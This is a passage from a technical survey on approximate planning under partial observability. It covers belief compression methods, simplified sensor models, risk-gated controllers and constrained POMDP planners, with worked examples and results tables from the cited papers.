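Repeated rounding can produce a large error even when each rounding is small. Suppose a hazard appears with probability 1% each minute and then stays. After 50 minutes without any observations, the correct probability that the hazard is present is 39.5%. A planner that rounds probabilities below 5% to zero after every update never predicts more than 1%, because each minute it predicts 1% and rounds that to zero. At minute 50 it still acts, although the true expected value of acting is about −39.

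### Preserving the shape of a belief

A few numbers, rather than thousands, are usually enough to describe where a robot might be in a large building, because most of the probability lies in one or two clusters that can be described by their positions and widths. Roy, Gordon and Thrun (2005), in *Finding Approximate POMDP Solutions Through Belief Compression*, learn this kind of description from sample beliefs.

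The standard tool for compressing beliefs is principal component analysis (PCA), which approximates each belief as a weighted sum of a few fixed patterns. Ordinary PCA minimises squared error and treats a belief like any other list of numbers, so its reconstructions can contain negative probabilities. Its errors were worst in regions of low probability, where rare hazards lie.

Exponential-family PCA uses the reconstruction

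$$\hat b = e^{U\tilde b},$$

where $U$ holds the patterns and $\tilde b$ is the short list of numbers for this belief. The exponential makes every reconstructed probability positive. The method minimises

$$\sum_s \Big[ b(s)\ln\frac{b(s)}{\hat b(s)} - b(s) + \hat b(s) \Big],$$

which penalises errors in small probabilities more heavily. Reconstructing 0.50 as 0.48 and reconstructing 0.02 as 0.0001 add almost the same squared error, about 0.0004 each. Under the new measure, the error in the small probability counts about 200 times as much.

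In the 2005 tests, ordinary PCA needed 10 to 15 patterns to represent beliefs that varied in only three ways in an artificial maze with 200 states, while exponential-family PCA needed four. For a simulated robot on a map with 799 grid cells, five numbers reduced the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to 0.02. Six numbers were enough for a retirement-home map with about 8,000 cells, at a time when exact planners could typically handle only a few hundred states.

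The same work shows why a navigation planner should keep some description of its uncertainty. With short-range sensors, a planner that used a single estimate of the robot's position let the robot drift off course until its estimate wrongly placed it at the goal. A planner that accounted for the uncertainty kept the robot near walls, where it could locate itself, and the robot reached the goal reliably.

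But a low divergence does not guarantee a safe decision. If a reconstruction lowers the probability of the hazard in the first example from 2% to 0.5%, the planner now acts, even though the divergence is only 0.013, less than the average in the robot test. The method does not distinguish a hazardous state from a harmless one with the same probability.

The compression also depends on which beliefs are sampled. Roy and colleagues collected 500 by driving the simulated robot with a simple controller. They argue that it is acceptable for a planner to confuse beliefs it will almost never encounter. This is reasonable for average reward, but a claim about rare failures may depend on those beliefs. Because the compression is nonlinear, the value function may no longer be convex. In that case, planners that rely on convexity don't work, and the bounds from point-based solvers are unavailable.

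### Preserving the decisions

In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2000) judge a compressed belief by how much reward the agent loses by using it. In their example, a factory machine that is faulty with probability 0.5 stamps four parts. Each of the first two parts is defective with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is not. For each of the last two, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.05. The factory processes the first two parts separately and the last two together. If both of the last two are defective, processing them costs 2,000, which might represent a destroyed machine.

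The factory decides about each of the first two parts separately, so the strong correlation between their defects doesn't affect its decisions. The weak correlation between defects in the last two parts does, because the factory processes or rejects those parts together. The probability that both are defective is 0.625%, so processing them has an expected value of 2.3. Rejecting them earns 3.3, so the exact plan rejects them. A planner that treats the two defects as independent computes a probability of 0.5625% and an expected value of 3.55, so it processes them. On average it earns 1.0 less than the exact plan, and it incurs the 2,000 cost in 0.625% of runs, which the exact plan never does.

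If the planner can keep only one of the two correlations, using any of three common measures of distance between beliefs, including Kullback–Leibler divergence, would lead it to keep the wrong one. Poupart and Boutilier also tried 1,000 random prior probabilities of a faulty machine. Keeping only the correlation between the first two parts led to a wrong action in 520 of these cases, with an average loss of 0.69.

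Their plan-switching bound measures how much such mistakes can cost. For each of its alpha vectors $\alpha$, the planner finds the switch set $Sw(\alpha)$. This contains every vector $\alpha'$ that compression could make look best at some belief where $\alpha$ should be chosen. The largest loss from one switch is

$$B = \max_{\alpha}\;\max_{\alpha' \in Sw(\alpha)}\;\max_s\,[\alpha(s)-\alpha'(s)],$$

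and if the agent compresses its belief at every step forever, the total loss is at most $B/(1-\gamma)$.

In the opening example, acting has the vector (1, −100) and declining has (0, 0). Rounding can switch the agent from declining to acting. Subtracting the vector for acting from the vector for declining gives −1 if the hazard is absent and 100 if it is present, so $B$ is 100. At γ = 0.95, the bound on the total loss is 2,000.

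The formula has to allow for any true belief, because earlier compression may already have made the agent's belief wrong. If the belief was correct beforehand, rounding away a probability below 5% can lose at most 4.05, which makes the formula look far too pessimistic. But in the 50-minute example, the last rounding removed only 1% of the probability and led to a loss of 39. Poupart and Boutilier also derive a tighter bound by tracking which plans the agent could follow after several switches, although in the worst case this multiplies the solver's work by the number of vectors.

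The bound is most useful when it is zero. If no vector can switch to another, the agent follows the same plan it would have followed with the full belief, so the failure probability is also unchanged. In the factory, Poupart and Boutilier's search found a description that never tracks more than two variables jointly and still guarantees optimal actions. A bound above zero limits the loss of value, but the limit on extra failures can be as loose as for any other ε-optimal plan.

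### When a tiny compression error ruins the plan

In 2002, the same two researchers introduced value-directed compression, which shrinks the model before planning. Suppose a forklift can approach from the left or the right, and both cases have the same rewards and future. Their probabilities can then be added, so a belief of (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) becomes (0.90, 0.10) without changing any plan's value.

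In general, a matrix $F$ turns a belief $b$ into a shorter list $\tilde b = F^\top b$. No value is lost if smaller reward and transition matrices, $\tilde R$ and $\tilde T$, satisfy

$$R = F\tilde R \quad\text{and}\quad T^{a,o}F = F\tilde T^{a,o}$$

for every action $a$ and observation $o$, where $T^{a,o}$ combines the transition and observation probabilities. The first equation means that the short list determines the expected reward, and the second that it also determines the next short list. To build $F$, the algorithm starts with the reward vectors, multiplies them by the transition matrices, and keeps each result that earlier columns can't reproduce. If this takes too many columns, it stops early and accepts some error.

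Wang, Crook and colleagues (2015), in *On the Linear Belief Compression of POMDPs*, re-examined the method and found two serious flaws. The original work had proved that the value error is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_R + \gamma\,\epsilon_T\,|O|\,\lVert\tilde V^*\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_T$ are the errors in the two equations, $|O|$ is the number of observations and $\tilde V^*$ is the value function of the compressed model. But the bound contains the compressed value itself. If the calculation of that value diverges, the bound is infinite, however small the two errors are.

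Normally, each backup in value iteration multiplies earlier errors by at most the discount factor γ, so they shrink toward zero. Compression introduces a matrix $A = FF^\dagger$ into each backup, where $F^\dagger$ is a form of inverse of $F$, and this bound becomes $\gamma\lVert A\rVert_\infty$. If γ = 0.95 and $\lVert A\rVert_\infty = 1.1$, the bound is 1.045, and in the worst case an error of $10^{-10}$ exceeds 1 after about 520 backups.

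The second flaw is that $F$ can contain negative numbers. Solvers discard a vector if another is at least as large in every entry, which is valid only when beliefs have no negative entries. If the compressed belief is (1, −0.5), the vector (2, 4) is worth 0 and the smaller vector (2, 1) is worth 1.5, so the solver discards the better plan.

Both flaws appeared in the 2015 tests. Two of the versions were nominally lossless and differed in how they decided that a new column was redundant. The third had a fixed number of columns. The average rewards were:

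| Problem | Lossless, by matrix rank | Lossless, by error threshold | Fixed size | No compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | −5.52 | −14.36 | 10.88 | 11.16 |
| Hallway2 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

On Hallway2, the rank-based version had a compression error of around $10^{-10}$, but its computed values diverged and its policy earned almost nothing. On Coffee, the threshold version settled on an unreasonably high value for a policy that actually earned −14.36. A user who trusted the solver's output would have had no warning. Without compression, a point-based solver's value is a lower bound on what its plan earns. Compression removed that guarantee here.

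Other linear methods avoid negative numbers by using nonnegative matrix factorisation, which approximates sampled beliefs as sums of nonnegative patterns. These methods roughly control the norm of $A$, so divergence is less of a problem. But Wang and colleagues show that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a good policy. Even if the method reproduces the current belief exactly, it may distort later beliefs, which also determine the plan's value.

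The replacement method keeps the matrix nonnegative and penalises a large norm directly. It outperformed the earlier nonnegative methods on four larger problems. In practice, $\gamma\lVert A\rVert_\infty$ was allowed to rise slightly above 1 because this usually did no harm, but the method's convergence proof does not apply above 1.

### Planning with a simpler sensor model

A planner can keep the full belief and simplify the model of future observations instead. A robot's camera model may be a neural network that is too slow to run thousands of times per decision. Lev-Yehudi, Barenboim and Indelman (2023), in *Simplifying Complex Observation Models in Continuous POMDP Planning with Probabilistic Guarantees*, use a cheaper model $q$ for planning and keep the original model $p$ for updating the belief after real observations. They measure the difference between the models in each state $x$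 by

$$\Delta(x) = \int |p(z\mid x)-q(z\mid x)|\,dz,$$

which ranges from 0 to 2. If the original warehouse sensor is right 80% of the time and the simplified one 85%, the difference is 0.1. For any fixed policy, they prove that

$$|V^p - V^q| \le \sum_i V_i^{\max}\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(x_i)],$$

where $V_i^{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the total reward from step $i$ onwards. If that is 100, a difference of 0.1 at one future step adds 10 to the bound.

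Before deployment, the robot measures the differences between the slow model and its simpler replacement at sampled states. During planning, it weights these differences by the probability of reaching similar states, so it doesn't have to run the slow model. Sampling makes the final guarantee probabilistic, and its proof assumes that the particle filter never resamples.

The theorem can also bound the probability of failure directly. If failure is permanent in the model and the only reward is 1 for having failed by the end, every $V_i^{\max}$ is 1. The failure probabilities under the two models then differ by at most the expected sum of the per-step differences. Over ten steps, a difference of 0.001 per step gives a useful bound of one percentage point, but a difference of 0.1 gives a bound of 1, which is useless because two probabilities can never differ by more than that. An almost-sure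 claim that holds in the simplified model can fail in the original however small the difference is. If the original sensor misses one forklift in a thousand and the simplified sensor misses none, the difference is only 0.002, but a plan that is safe in the simplified model can still cause a collision.

In a 2023 simulation, a robot had to reach a gate without hitting a wall. It could locate itself well only near some beacons. There, the original sensor model combined 1,126 Gaussian distributions, and the simplified model used one. The simplification greatly reduced planning time. But a planner that cautiously chose the action with the highest lower bound tended to keep the robot away from the beacons, its best source of information, because the two models disagreed near them.

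### Keeping only the predicted risk

*Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) describes a controller that doesn't track a belief at all. Instead, it summarises the last few observations and actions, and a trained predictor estimates how likely each possible action is to cause a safety violation soon. The controller rejects actions whose predicted risk $\hat\rho$ is above a threshold, set at 0.25 in the main glucose tests. If every action's predicted risk is above the threshold, the controller takes the action with the lowest.

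For each remaining action, it has several learned estimates of long-term reward. It combines the highest, $Q^+$, and the lowest, $Q^-$, into a score of $(1-\hat\rho)Q^+ + \hat\rho Q^-$. If the estimates range from 4 to 10, an action with a risk $\hat\rho$ of 0.05 scores 9.7 and one with a risk of 0.20 scores 8.8.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on simulated diabetes patients, ten in each age group, over 14 days. The controller chose insulin doses every three minutes without seeing meals or the insulin's delayed effects directly. They compared it with a POMDP planner, with the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, and with a safety-oriented version of PPO. The table gives the average share of time that blood glucose was in the target range or dangerously low, below 70 mg/dL:

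| Controller | Adults, in range | Adults, too low | Adolescents, in range | Adolescents, too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk | 82.0% | 4.2% | 71.6% | 11.2% |
| POMDP planner | 74.4% | 11.6% | 56.9% | 10.0% |
| PPO | 77.3% | 2.2% | 65.7% | 13.8% |
| Safe-PPO | 76.0% | 1.9% | 66.3% | 13.3% |

The new controller kept glucose in range the longest and ran in about a tenth of the POMDP planner's time. But adults using it spent about 14 hours of the two weeks below 70 mg/dL, compared with about 6 hours under Safe-PPO. Results varied widely between patients. Separate hard-coded rules stopped insulin when glucose was clearly low or falling, so the results can't be attributed to the risk predictor alone. On a robot navigation task, the method had an average safety cost of 37, compared with 110 for PPO. Another method reached 6 but earned almost no reward.

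The predicted risk closely matched the risk calculated afterwards from the next glucose reading. But small risks at each step add up, so a controller could stay within the 25% threshold at all 480 decisions in a day and still be almost certain to cause a violation.

The theory assumes that the influence of old observations fades exponentially. In the glucose tests the window covered 24 minutes, so a warning from half an hour earlier would be lost, even if it concerned a permanent fault that a full belief would still reflect. The proof that the controller rejects unsafe actions also assumes that, with high probability, the predictor is accurate for every history and action. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single risk number can't generally replace a full belief.

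Agents built on language models often have no explicit belief either, only a text log of what has happened. Chattopadhayay and Halder measured how much a belief helps GPT-4o, an older model, on the two-door tiger task. One version received exact probabilities from a separate Bayesian filter, one kept a description of its uncertainty in words, and one saw only the latest reading. Each reading is right 85% of the time, and opening the correct door gives a reward of 10, while the wrong one gives a penalty of 100. The expected value of opening a door is −6.5 after one reading and rises to 6.7 after two readings that agree.

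With the filter, the model usually listened more than once and succeeded in 38 of 40 runs. The other two versions always opened a door after the first reading and succeeded in 32. This evidence is weak because a repeat with the filter succeeded in only 21 of 25 runs, and on a larger network-attack task the differences in reward were within the noise. The tests also didn't include a version that could read the whole log, so they don't show how much worse a log is than a belief.

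### Keeping every possible state

A claim about value still holds after compression when the error bound is in units of value, as the plan-switching and sensor-model bounds are, and is small enough to be useful. An almost-sure claim depends only on which states are possible, so the compressed description may add states to the belief support but must never drop one. A policy that is safe from every state in a set is also safe from every state in any subset, but a policy that is safe from the subset may not be safe from the states left out.

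Ignoring correlations passes this test. If two facts can be true together, each has a positive probability, so the product of their probabilities is also positive. But ignoring correlations also makes impossible combinations look possible. Suppose a robot knows that exactly one of two tunnels has collapsed, then sees that it is the left one. With the full belief, the robot knows that the right tunnel is open. If it tracks the tunnels independently, it still gives the right tunnel a 50% chance of having collapsed, so it stays out, remaining safe but failing to finish its task.

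Exponential-family PCA gives some probability to every state, including those the robot has ruled out. Few actions are safe from every state on a map, so if the planner required safety in every state with nonzero probability, the robot could hardly move. Rounding the smallest probabilities to zero would let it move again, but could also remove a state that is both possible and dangerous. Value-directed compression reduces the robot's belief to a short list of numbers, which may not show which states are possible.

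A designer can avoid the problem by storing the support separately, at one bit per state, and updating it exactly. This takes 125 kilobytes for a model with a million states, but would take about 140 terabytes for one with 50 yes-or-no variables. The larger model would need a shorter description of the support, which may include extra states but never leaves out a possible one.

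## Do explicit safety limits hold when the plan is approximate?

A constrained POMDP measures harm as a cost, separate from the reward. It maximizes the expected total reward, $V_R$, while requiring the expected total cost, $V_C$, to be at most $\hat c$. A robot can have several such costs, for example collisions and energy use, each with its own limit. Many planners enforce these limits by turning them into penalties in the reward, even though a limit sounds like a firmer promise than a penalty.

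### Putting a price on violations

The usual method rewrites the problem in its Lagrangian form:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \big[ V_R^\pi(b_0) - \lambda\,(V_C^\pi(b_0) - \hat c) \big].$$

The dual variable $\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of expected cost above the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, a large enough $\lambda$ makes its score arbitrarily low, which rules it out. For any fixed $\lambda$, the problem is an ordinary POMDP with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The solver can therefore use dual ascent, in which it repeatedly solves this POMDP, checks the expected cost, and raises $\lambda$ if the cost is above the limit or lowers it if the cost is below.

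The warehouse robot has a limit of 0.02 on its collision probability. Crossing after a clear reading has a collision probability of 0.04 and beats turning back whenever the penalty per collision is below 160. Suppose the penalty starts at 110 and each round changes it by 1,000 times the difference between the collision probability and the limit. Crossing is 0.02 over the limit, so the penalty rises to 130, then 150, then 170. At 170 the robot turns back, which is 0.02 under the limit, so the penalty drops to 150 and the two policies alternate from then on. Averaged over the rounds, the robot crosses half the time after a clear reading, which is the optimal policy under this limit. But a solver that stops early and returns only its latest policy gives the designer a robot that either never crosses or collides in 4% of runs, twice the limit.

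### A limit on the average

Ho and colleagues show that even an exact solution can lead to behavior its designer probably didn't want. In their example, a rover must drive through one of two tunnels in a cave. Tunnel A offers more reward, but it is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B has no rocks. The rover's sensor reports the terrain correctly 80% of the time, and the limit on expected cost is 5.

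After a report of rocks, tunnel A is rocky with probability 0.8 and has an expected cost of 8. After a report of clear ground, its expected cost is 2. The two reports are equally likely, so a policy of entering tunnel A whatever the sensor reports has an expected cost of 5, which is within the limit. This policy also earns the most reward, so it is optimal. But in half of all runs, the rover drives into a tunnel with an expected cost of 8 when a tunnel without rocks is available. Ho and colleagues call this stochastic self-destruction.

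The policy meets the limit because it leaves 3 units unused after the good report and uses them after the bad one. In the same way, a 1% limit on collisions would permit a policy that is certain to crash after a reading that occurs 1% of the time, provided it never crashes otherwise. A company with a thousand rovers and a fixed budget for wheels might accept such a trade, but a passenger in a single vehicle would not.

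A better solver can't fix this, because entering tunnel A is the right answer to the problem as stated. Banning random choices doesn't help either, since the policy in the example is already deterministic. Replanning makes the rover more cautious but can lose much of the reward. After a report of rocks, a rover that replans under a limit of 5 abandons tunnel A, although its first action made sense only if it was going to enter. In a simplified version of the cave, the original plan earns 12, while the rover that replans averaged 6.12. A different first action would have earned 10 without ever exceeding the limit.

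### A limit at every belief

Ho and colleagues' remedy is to apply the limit again at every belief the agent can reach. Let $W(h_t)$ be the expected cost already incurred along the history $h_t$. A policy is admissible only if, after every possible history,

$$W(h_t) + \gamma^t V_C^\pi(b_t) \le \hat c .$$

The planner can enforce this by carrying a remaining budget $d$, which starts at $\hat c$ and changes after each action according to

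$$d(h_{t+1}) = \frac{d(h_t) - C(b_t,a_t)}{\gamma},$$

where $C(b_t,a_t)$ is the action's expected cost at the current belief. The rover has incurred no cost when its sensor reports rocks, so its budget is still 5. Tunnel A would cost 8 and is ruled out, whatever the rover would have done after the other report.

The recursive limit makes planning easier in one respect, because the belief and the remaining budget together contain everything the planner needs to once again solve the problem one step at a time. If any admissible policy exists, at least one optimal policy is also deterministic. Each action has to be acceptable by itself, whereas the ordinary limit lets an agent mix an action that exceeds the limit with one that stays well below it.

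The extra protection can greatly reduce reward. With a limit of 0.05, the warehouse robot could previously cross after a clear reading because its collision probability, averaged over all readings, was 0.04. The recursive limit instead applies to the probability given a clear reading, which is 0.059, so the robot can't cross and earns no reward. The recursive limit also still bounds only an expected value, so a single run can exceed it. For example, the rover is allowed to enter tunnel A after a report of clear ground, but in 20% of those cases it hits rocks and incurs a penalty of 10, twice its limit.

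The remedy also leaves open the loophole that discounting creates. The formula divides by $\gamma$, so an unused budget grows at every step. At $\gamma$ = 0.95, a budget of 0.01 exceeds 1 after 90 steps without cost, and from then on the recursive limit permits a failure with a cost of 1 even if it is certain to happen.

To see how often the difference matters, Ho and colleagues compared CGCP with ARCS, their own solver for recursive limits. CGCP solves ordinary constrained POMDPs by calling SARSOP repeatedly with different penalty weights on the constraint. They counted a run as a violation if the remaining budget $d$ fell below zero.

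| Task | CGCP, violations | CGCP, reward | CGCP with replanning, violations | CGCP with replanning, reward | ARCS, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 51% | 12.00 | 0% | 6.12 | 10.00 |
| Tiger behind a door | 75% | −1.69 | 14% | −2.98 | −5.75 |
| Rock samples, 4×4 grid | 51% | 10.43 | 78% | 1.68 | 6.52 |
| Rock samples, 5×5 grid | 41% | 11.98 | 18% | 9.64 | 11.77 |
| Rock samples, 7×7 grid | 36% | 10.78 | 20% | 11.17 | 6.61 |
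| Three tunnels | 50% | 1.61 | 31% | 1.22 | 1.03 |

ARCS had no violations on any task. CGCP, which limits only the average cost, exceeded the limit in 36% to 75% of runs, even though its average cost on every task was either below the limit or less than 4% above it. In the task with three tunnels, CGCP entered the most rewarding tunnel 51% of the time even after seeing that it was rocky, while ARCS never entered it. This caution reduced ARCS's reward by amounts ranging from almost nothing on the 5×5 grid to more than a third on the other two grids and in the three tunnels.

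ARCS builds a tree in which each node holds a belief, a remaining budget $d$, and upper and lower bounds on reward and cost. Before the search, it computes a policy that minimizes cost, which it follows from each leaf of the tree. To certify a plan, it must show that this policy stays within the remaining budget forever from every leaf. This holds at a leaf if the policy's expected cost from there is zero, or if $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma) \le d$, where $C_{\max}$ is the policy's highest expected one-step cost from any belief.

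If ARCS stops, its policy is admissible and ε-optimal, but it may never stop because the test is conservative. With $C_{\max}$ = 1, $\gamma$ = 0.95 and a budget of 5, the sum on the left is 20, so the test fails and the formula guarantees safety for only the next five steps, even if the low-cost policy would incur almost no cost. If a user sets a time limit, ARCS returns the best policy found so far and the number of steps for which that policy is guaranteed to stay within budget. Ho and colleagues found certified policies on all six tasks within five minutes, but the tasks were small. When the cost limit was too high to matter, ARCS could guarantee a reward of only 14.9 on the 5×5 grid in that time, compared with 23.9 for SARSOP.

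### Searching with one price

ARCS and CGCP plan before the agent starts. For larger problems, designers use online planners, and here planning error adds its own violations. Lee and colleagues introduced CC-POMCP in 2018 as a version of POMCP with a cost limit. For every action at every history, it keeps an average of simulated reward, $\hat Q_R$, and an average of simulated cost, $\hat Q_C$. During the search it takes the action with the highest value of

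$$\hat Q_R(h,a) - \lambda\,\hat Q_C(h,a) + \kappa\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}},$$

where the last term is POMCP's usual bonus for rarely tried actions. After each simulation, CC-POMCP compares the estimated cost of its preferred first action with the limit and moves the price $\lambda$ up or down. Once the robot has acted, the planner subtracts the estimated cost of that action from the budget and starts again. Jamgochian and colleagues extended the method to continuous actions and observations. Their planner, CPOMCPOW, uses progressive widening to limit the number of branches, as POMCPOW does.

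Both planners use the same penalty per unit of cost everywhere in the tree. In *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent*, Stocco, Chundi and colleagues (2024) argue that this misdirects the search. Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 1 can stay at its depot, for a reward of 1 at no cost, or enter a corridor. In the corridor it can drive slowly, for a reward of 3 at a cost of 1, or fast, for a reward of 10 at a cost of 3. Driving fast scores highest when the penalty is below 3, and staying at the depot scores highest when it is above 3. Driving slowly is the best single plan within the limit, but it never scores highest at any penalty, so the search spends little time on it.

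An exact solver would send the robot through the corridor fast in a third of runs and keep it at the depot in the rest. This earns 4 on average at an average cost of exactly 1, but each fast run incurs three times the permitted cost. A single penalty weight on cost is therefore correct when the limit applies to the average. It works badly when the designer wants every run to stay within the limit, or when the planner has to commit to one course of action after a limited search.

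Stocco and colleagues give every history its own price. A new node copies its parent's price and then adjusts it according to the budget that remains at that point, using the same budget formula as Ho and colleagues but with estimated costs. In the corridor example, a price of 1 at the depot and 4 in the corridor leads the search to the slow route. They compared each planner with its modified version on three tasks, counting the share of runs that ended over budget:

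| Task | Cost limit | Average cost, one price | Average cost, local prices | Runs over budget, one price | Runs over budget, local prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained Tiger | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 59% | 27% |
| Constrained LightDark | 0.1 | 0.092 | 0.017 | 10% | 2% |
| Carbon storage | 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 80% | 90% |

In Constrained Tiger, the single penalty for violations settled at a low value, and the agent opened a door without listening for the tiger. Local penalties were higher at the first decision than at later ones, so the agent listened first. This halved the violations, but average reward fell sharply, from −4.83 to −16.17. In LightDark, a robot has to find its position near a light before it heads for a goal. The robot took the largest safe step towards the light in 82% of runs with local penalties, up from 65% with the single penalty, and its reward barely changed.

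Even with one price, the average cost on these two tasks was below the limit. The violations in the table are individual runs, which a limit on the average permits. In the carbon-storage task, however, the planner chose where and how fast to inject carbon dioxide underground, and the limit on leakage was zero, so any run with leakage broke it. Both versions leaked in most runs, though very little. The gap between 80% and 90% is one run out of ten, too small to show which version is better. More importantly, both versions only approached the limit of zero, since a finite price discourages leakage but can't rule it out. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that their planner offers no safety guarantee if it stops early. Local prices may need more time than a single price, because each one has to settle separately.

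### When exploration counts as risk

The cost estimates themselves have another problem. Tree search has to try bad actions to discover that they are bad, and the results of those trials stay in the averages. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2025), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that the estimated value of a history is

$$\hat V(h) = \sum_a \frac{N(h,a)}{N(h)}\,\hat Q(h,a),$$

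an average over everything the search has tried there, weighted by how often it tried it. Suppose a robot that turns into an aisle can then stop safely or drive into a shelf. If the search has tried stopping 90 times and the shelf 10 times, it estimates a 10% chance of collision for turning into the aisle. The real robot would simply stop. Under a limit of 5%, the planner rejects a perfectly safe turn.

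With a limit of zero, the effect gets worse as the search continues. Costs are never negative, so the estimated cost can exceed the limit but never fall below it, and dual ascent can only raise the penalty weight on cost. The best-scoring plan is then one that keeps even the actions tried during the search away from danger. Zhitnikov and Indelman saw this in a simulation of a robot vacuum cleaner that had to reach one wall of a room and avoid a forbidden rectangle. A planner based on dual ascent drove the robot as far from the rectangle as it could, and the robot never reached the wall.

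They also prove that if the actions are continuous and some set of dangerous ones has a positive probability of being sampled, an endless search will sample dangerous actions infinitely often. The averages could still end up right, because the share of simulations spent on dangerous actions could shrink towards zero. But a real planner stops within a few seconds, when that share may still be large.

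Their own method deletes dangerous actions from the tree. The designer chooses a minimum probability of being safe, $\delta$, and every belief the robot might reach has to meet it. Whenever a simulation adds a belief that falls short, the planner removes the action that led there, with everything below it. It then corrects the totals at that history,

$$N(h) \leftarrow N(h) - N(h,a), \qquad S(h) \leftarrow S(h) - N(h,a)\,\hat Q(h,a),$$

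where $S(h)$ is the sum of all simulated rewards from $h$, and repeats the correction at each earlier history up to the root. If 90 simulations of a safe route earned 5 on average and 10 simulations of a dangerous short cut earned 20, the average is 6.5 before the deletion and 5 afterwards. The dangerous short cut no longer makes the actions leading to it look better than they are.

The planner checks the belief after each action and again after the observation that follows. The first check covers all possible observations, because the probability of being safe before an observation is the average of the probabilities after it. If that average is below $\delta$, at least one observation must lead to an unacceptable belief, even if the search hasn't sampled it. On a task where a robot pushes a puck past an obstacle, adding the first check made the robot considerably safer, and the robot still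 got the puck to the goal.

In another test, a robot's position was uncertain within a range of two units, and its goal was to stop in an interval 1.5 units wide between a cliff and a pit. One long jump would move it towards the interval but could drop it into the pit. With few simulations per decision, the planner based on dual ascent had 16 collisions in 70 trials. The pruning planner, which required every particle to be safe, had none. Zero collisions in 70 trials is still compatible with a true collision rate of about 4%, so this test is evidence of a large improvement but not of near-perfect safety.

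The pruning planner has an anytime guarantee, meaning that whenever the search stops, every action left in the tree has passed all the checks made so far. This is stronger than a guarantee that holds only after infinitely many simulations, but it covers only the tree already built. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.95 and an action leaves the robot safe with probability 0.97. With 2% probability, the next observation is an alarm, after which the robot is safe with probability only 0.5. The planner should prune this action because 0.5 is below $\delta$, but the action passes the first check because its average is 0.97. If the search has sampled 20 observations after the action, there is a 67% chance that none was the alarm, in which case the dangerous action is still in the tree.

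The guarantee also assumes the particles are the true belief, so if they miss a hazard, a dangerous action can pass even when every particle is required to be safe. Zhitnikov and Indelman prove that a modified version of the planner converges at an exponential rate to the best reward achievable within the limit. But they can't say how fast the safety estimate converges, and they assume without proof that if it converges, it converges to the right value. Random motion must also be bounded, because otherwise every action would eventually produce an unsafe sample and the planner would delete all the actions.

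As with the requirement that Wang and colleagues placed on each belief, small permitted risks can add up over a run.

### Learning the probability of failure

A chance constraint avoids that accumulation because it limits the probability of failure over the whole run to a target $\Delta_0$. That probability is hard to estimate from a short search, since the failure may come long after the last step the search simulates. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to estimate it. The method builds on AlphaZero, which combined tree search with a neural network to play chess and Go.

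The network receives the mean and spread of the belief and returns three things: an estimate of the value, a suggestion of which actions to try, and an estimate of the probability of failing from now on. To train the last of these, the method simulates many runs and marks each step according to whether the run failed at that step or later. During the search, the planner combines the immediate probability of failure $p$ with the predicted later probability $p'$ as

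$$p + \eta_F\,(1-p)\,p',$$

where $\eta_F$ is a factor of at most 1 that can reduce the weight of future risk. With no reduction, an immediate risk of 1% and a later risk of 4% give a total of 4.96%. If a designer sets the factor below 1, the planner underestimates late failures, as it would with discounted costs.

At some beliefs, every action's estimated failure probability may be above the target, because the situation is dangerous or the estimates are poor, and a planner that forbade all such actions would have none left. ConstrainedZero therefore keeps a separate threshold $\Delta(b)$ at each belief and adjusts it whenever it updates an estimate. If the estimate is above the threshold, the threshold rises by $\eta(1-\Delta_0)$, and otherwise it falls by $\eta\Delta_0$, where $\Delta_0$ is the target and $\eta$ sets the step size. With a target of 1%, one estimate above the threshold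 raises it by as much as 99 estimates below would lower it. The planner also keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates at that belief, so at least one action is always available.

When choosing actions, the planner limits the estimated failure probability to the target or the adjusted threshold, whichever is higher, so a designer who sets a 1% target may get a robot that takes actions with an estimated failure probability of 5% or 20%. The rule that adjusts the threshold comes from a statistical method with a convergence proof, but it responds to how often estimates inside the search exceed the threshold. With a 1% target, the threshold stops drifting when the estimate is above it in about one update in a hundred, regardless of how often the robot actually fails.

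It nevertheless worked well in tests. Moss and colleagues ran each version 100 times on a localisation task, a model of an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a carbon-storage task. Each cell gives the failure rate, followed by the average return:

| Version | Localisation (target 1%) | Aircraft (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 1%; 13.07 | 0%; −0.74 | 5%; 2.62 |
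| Trained with a fixed threshold | 66%; 27.47 | 3%; −1.00 | 69%; 6.18 |
| Adaptive threshold, no network | 1%; 1.86 | 32%; 0.00 | 100%; 6.87 |
| Predicted failure only, one step ahead | 80%; 0.05 | 0%; −1.62 | 0%; 0.00 |

Surprisingly, the strict threshold produced many more failures than the flexible one. Moss and colleagues attribute this to the fixed threshold not accounting for what happens after the planner acts. The planner's scoring may also contribute. It gives every action above the threshold a score of zero, so when all the actions are above a fixed threshold, they tie, and the search does not favor the safest.

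A hundred runs are enough to distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 66% one, but not to confirm that a planner meets a 1% target. One failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from well under 0.1% to about 5%. Testing a target of one failure in a million this way would take millions of runs.

Zhitnikov and Indelman object that the network learns from simulated data, so its error in the real world is unknown. Nobody knows how large a network would have to be to predict failure without error. They don't prove that the error is large, but without a bound on it, an estimate of 0.5% doesn't establish that the true probability of failure is below 1%. Rare failures make this worse because the training runs may contain no example of them. The objection about averages also applies here, since an action may look safe at first and dangerous after more simulations, while its earlier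 results stay in the tree. Moss and colleagues accept that actual safety may deviate from the target when the estimates are approximate, and that a fixed threshold gives no guarantee either.

### Giving more weight to the worst states

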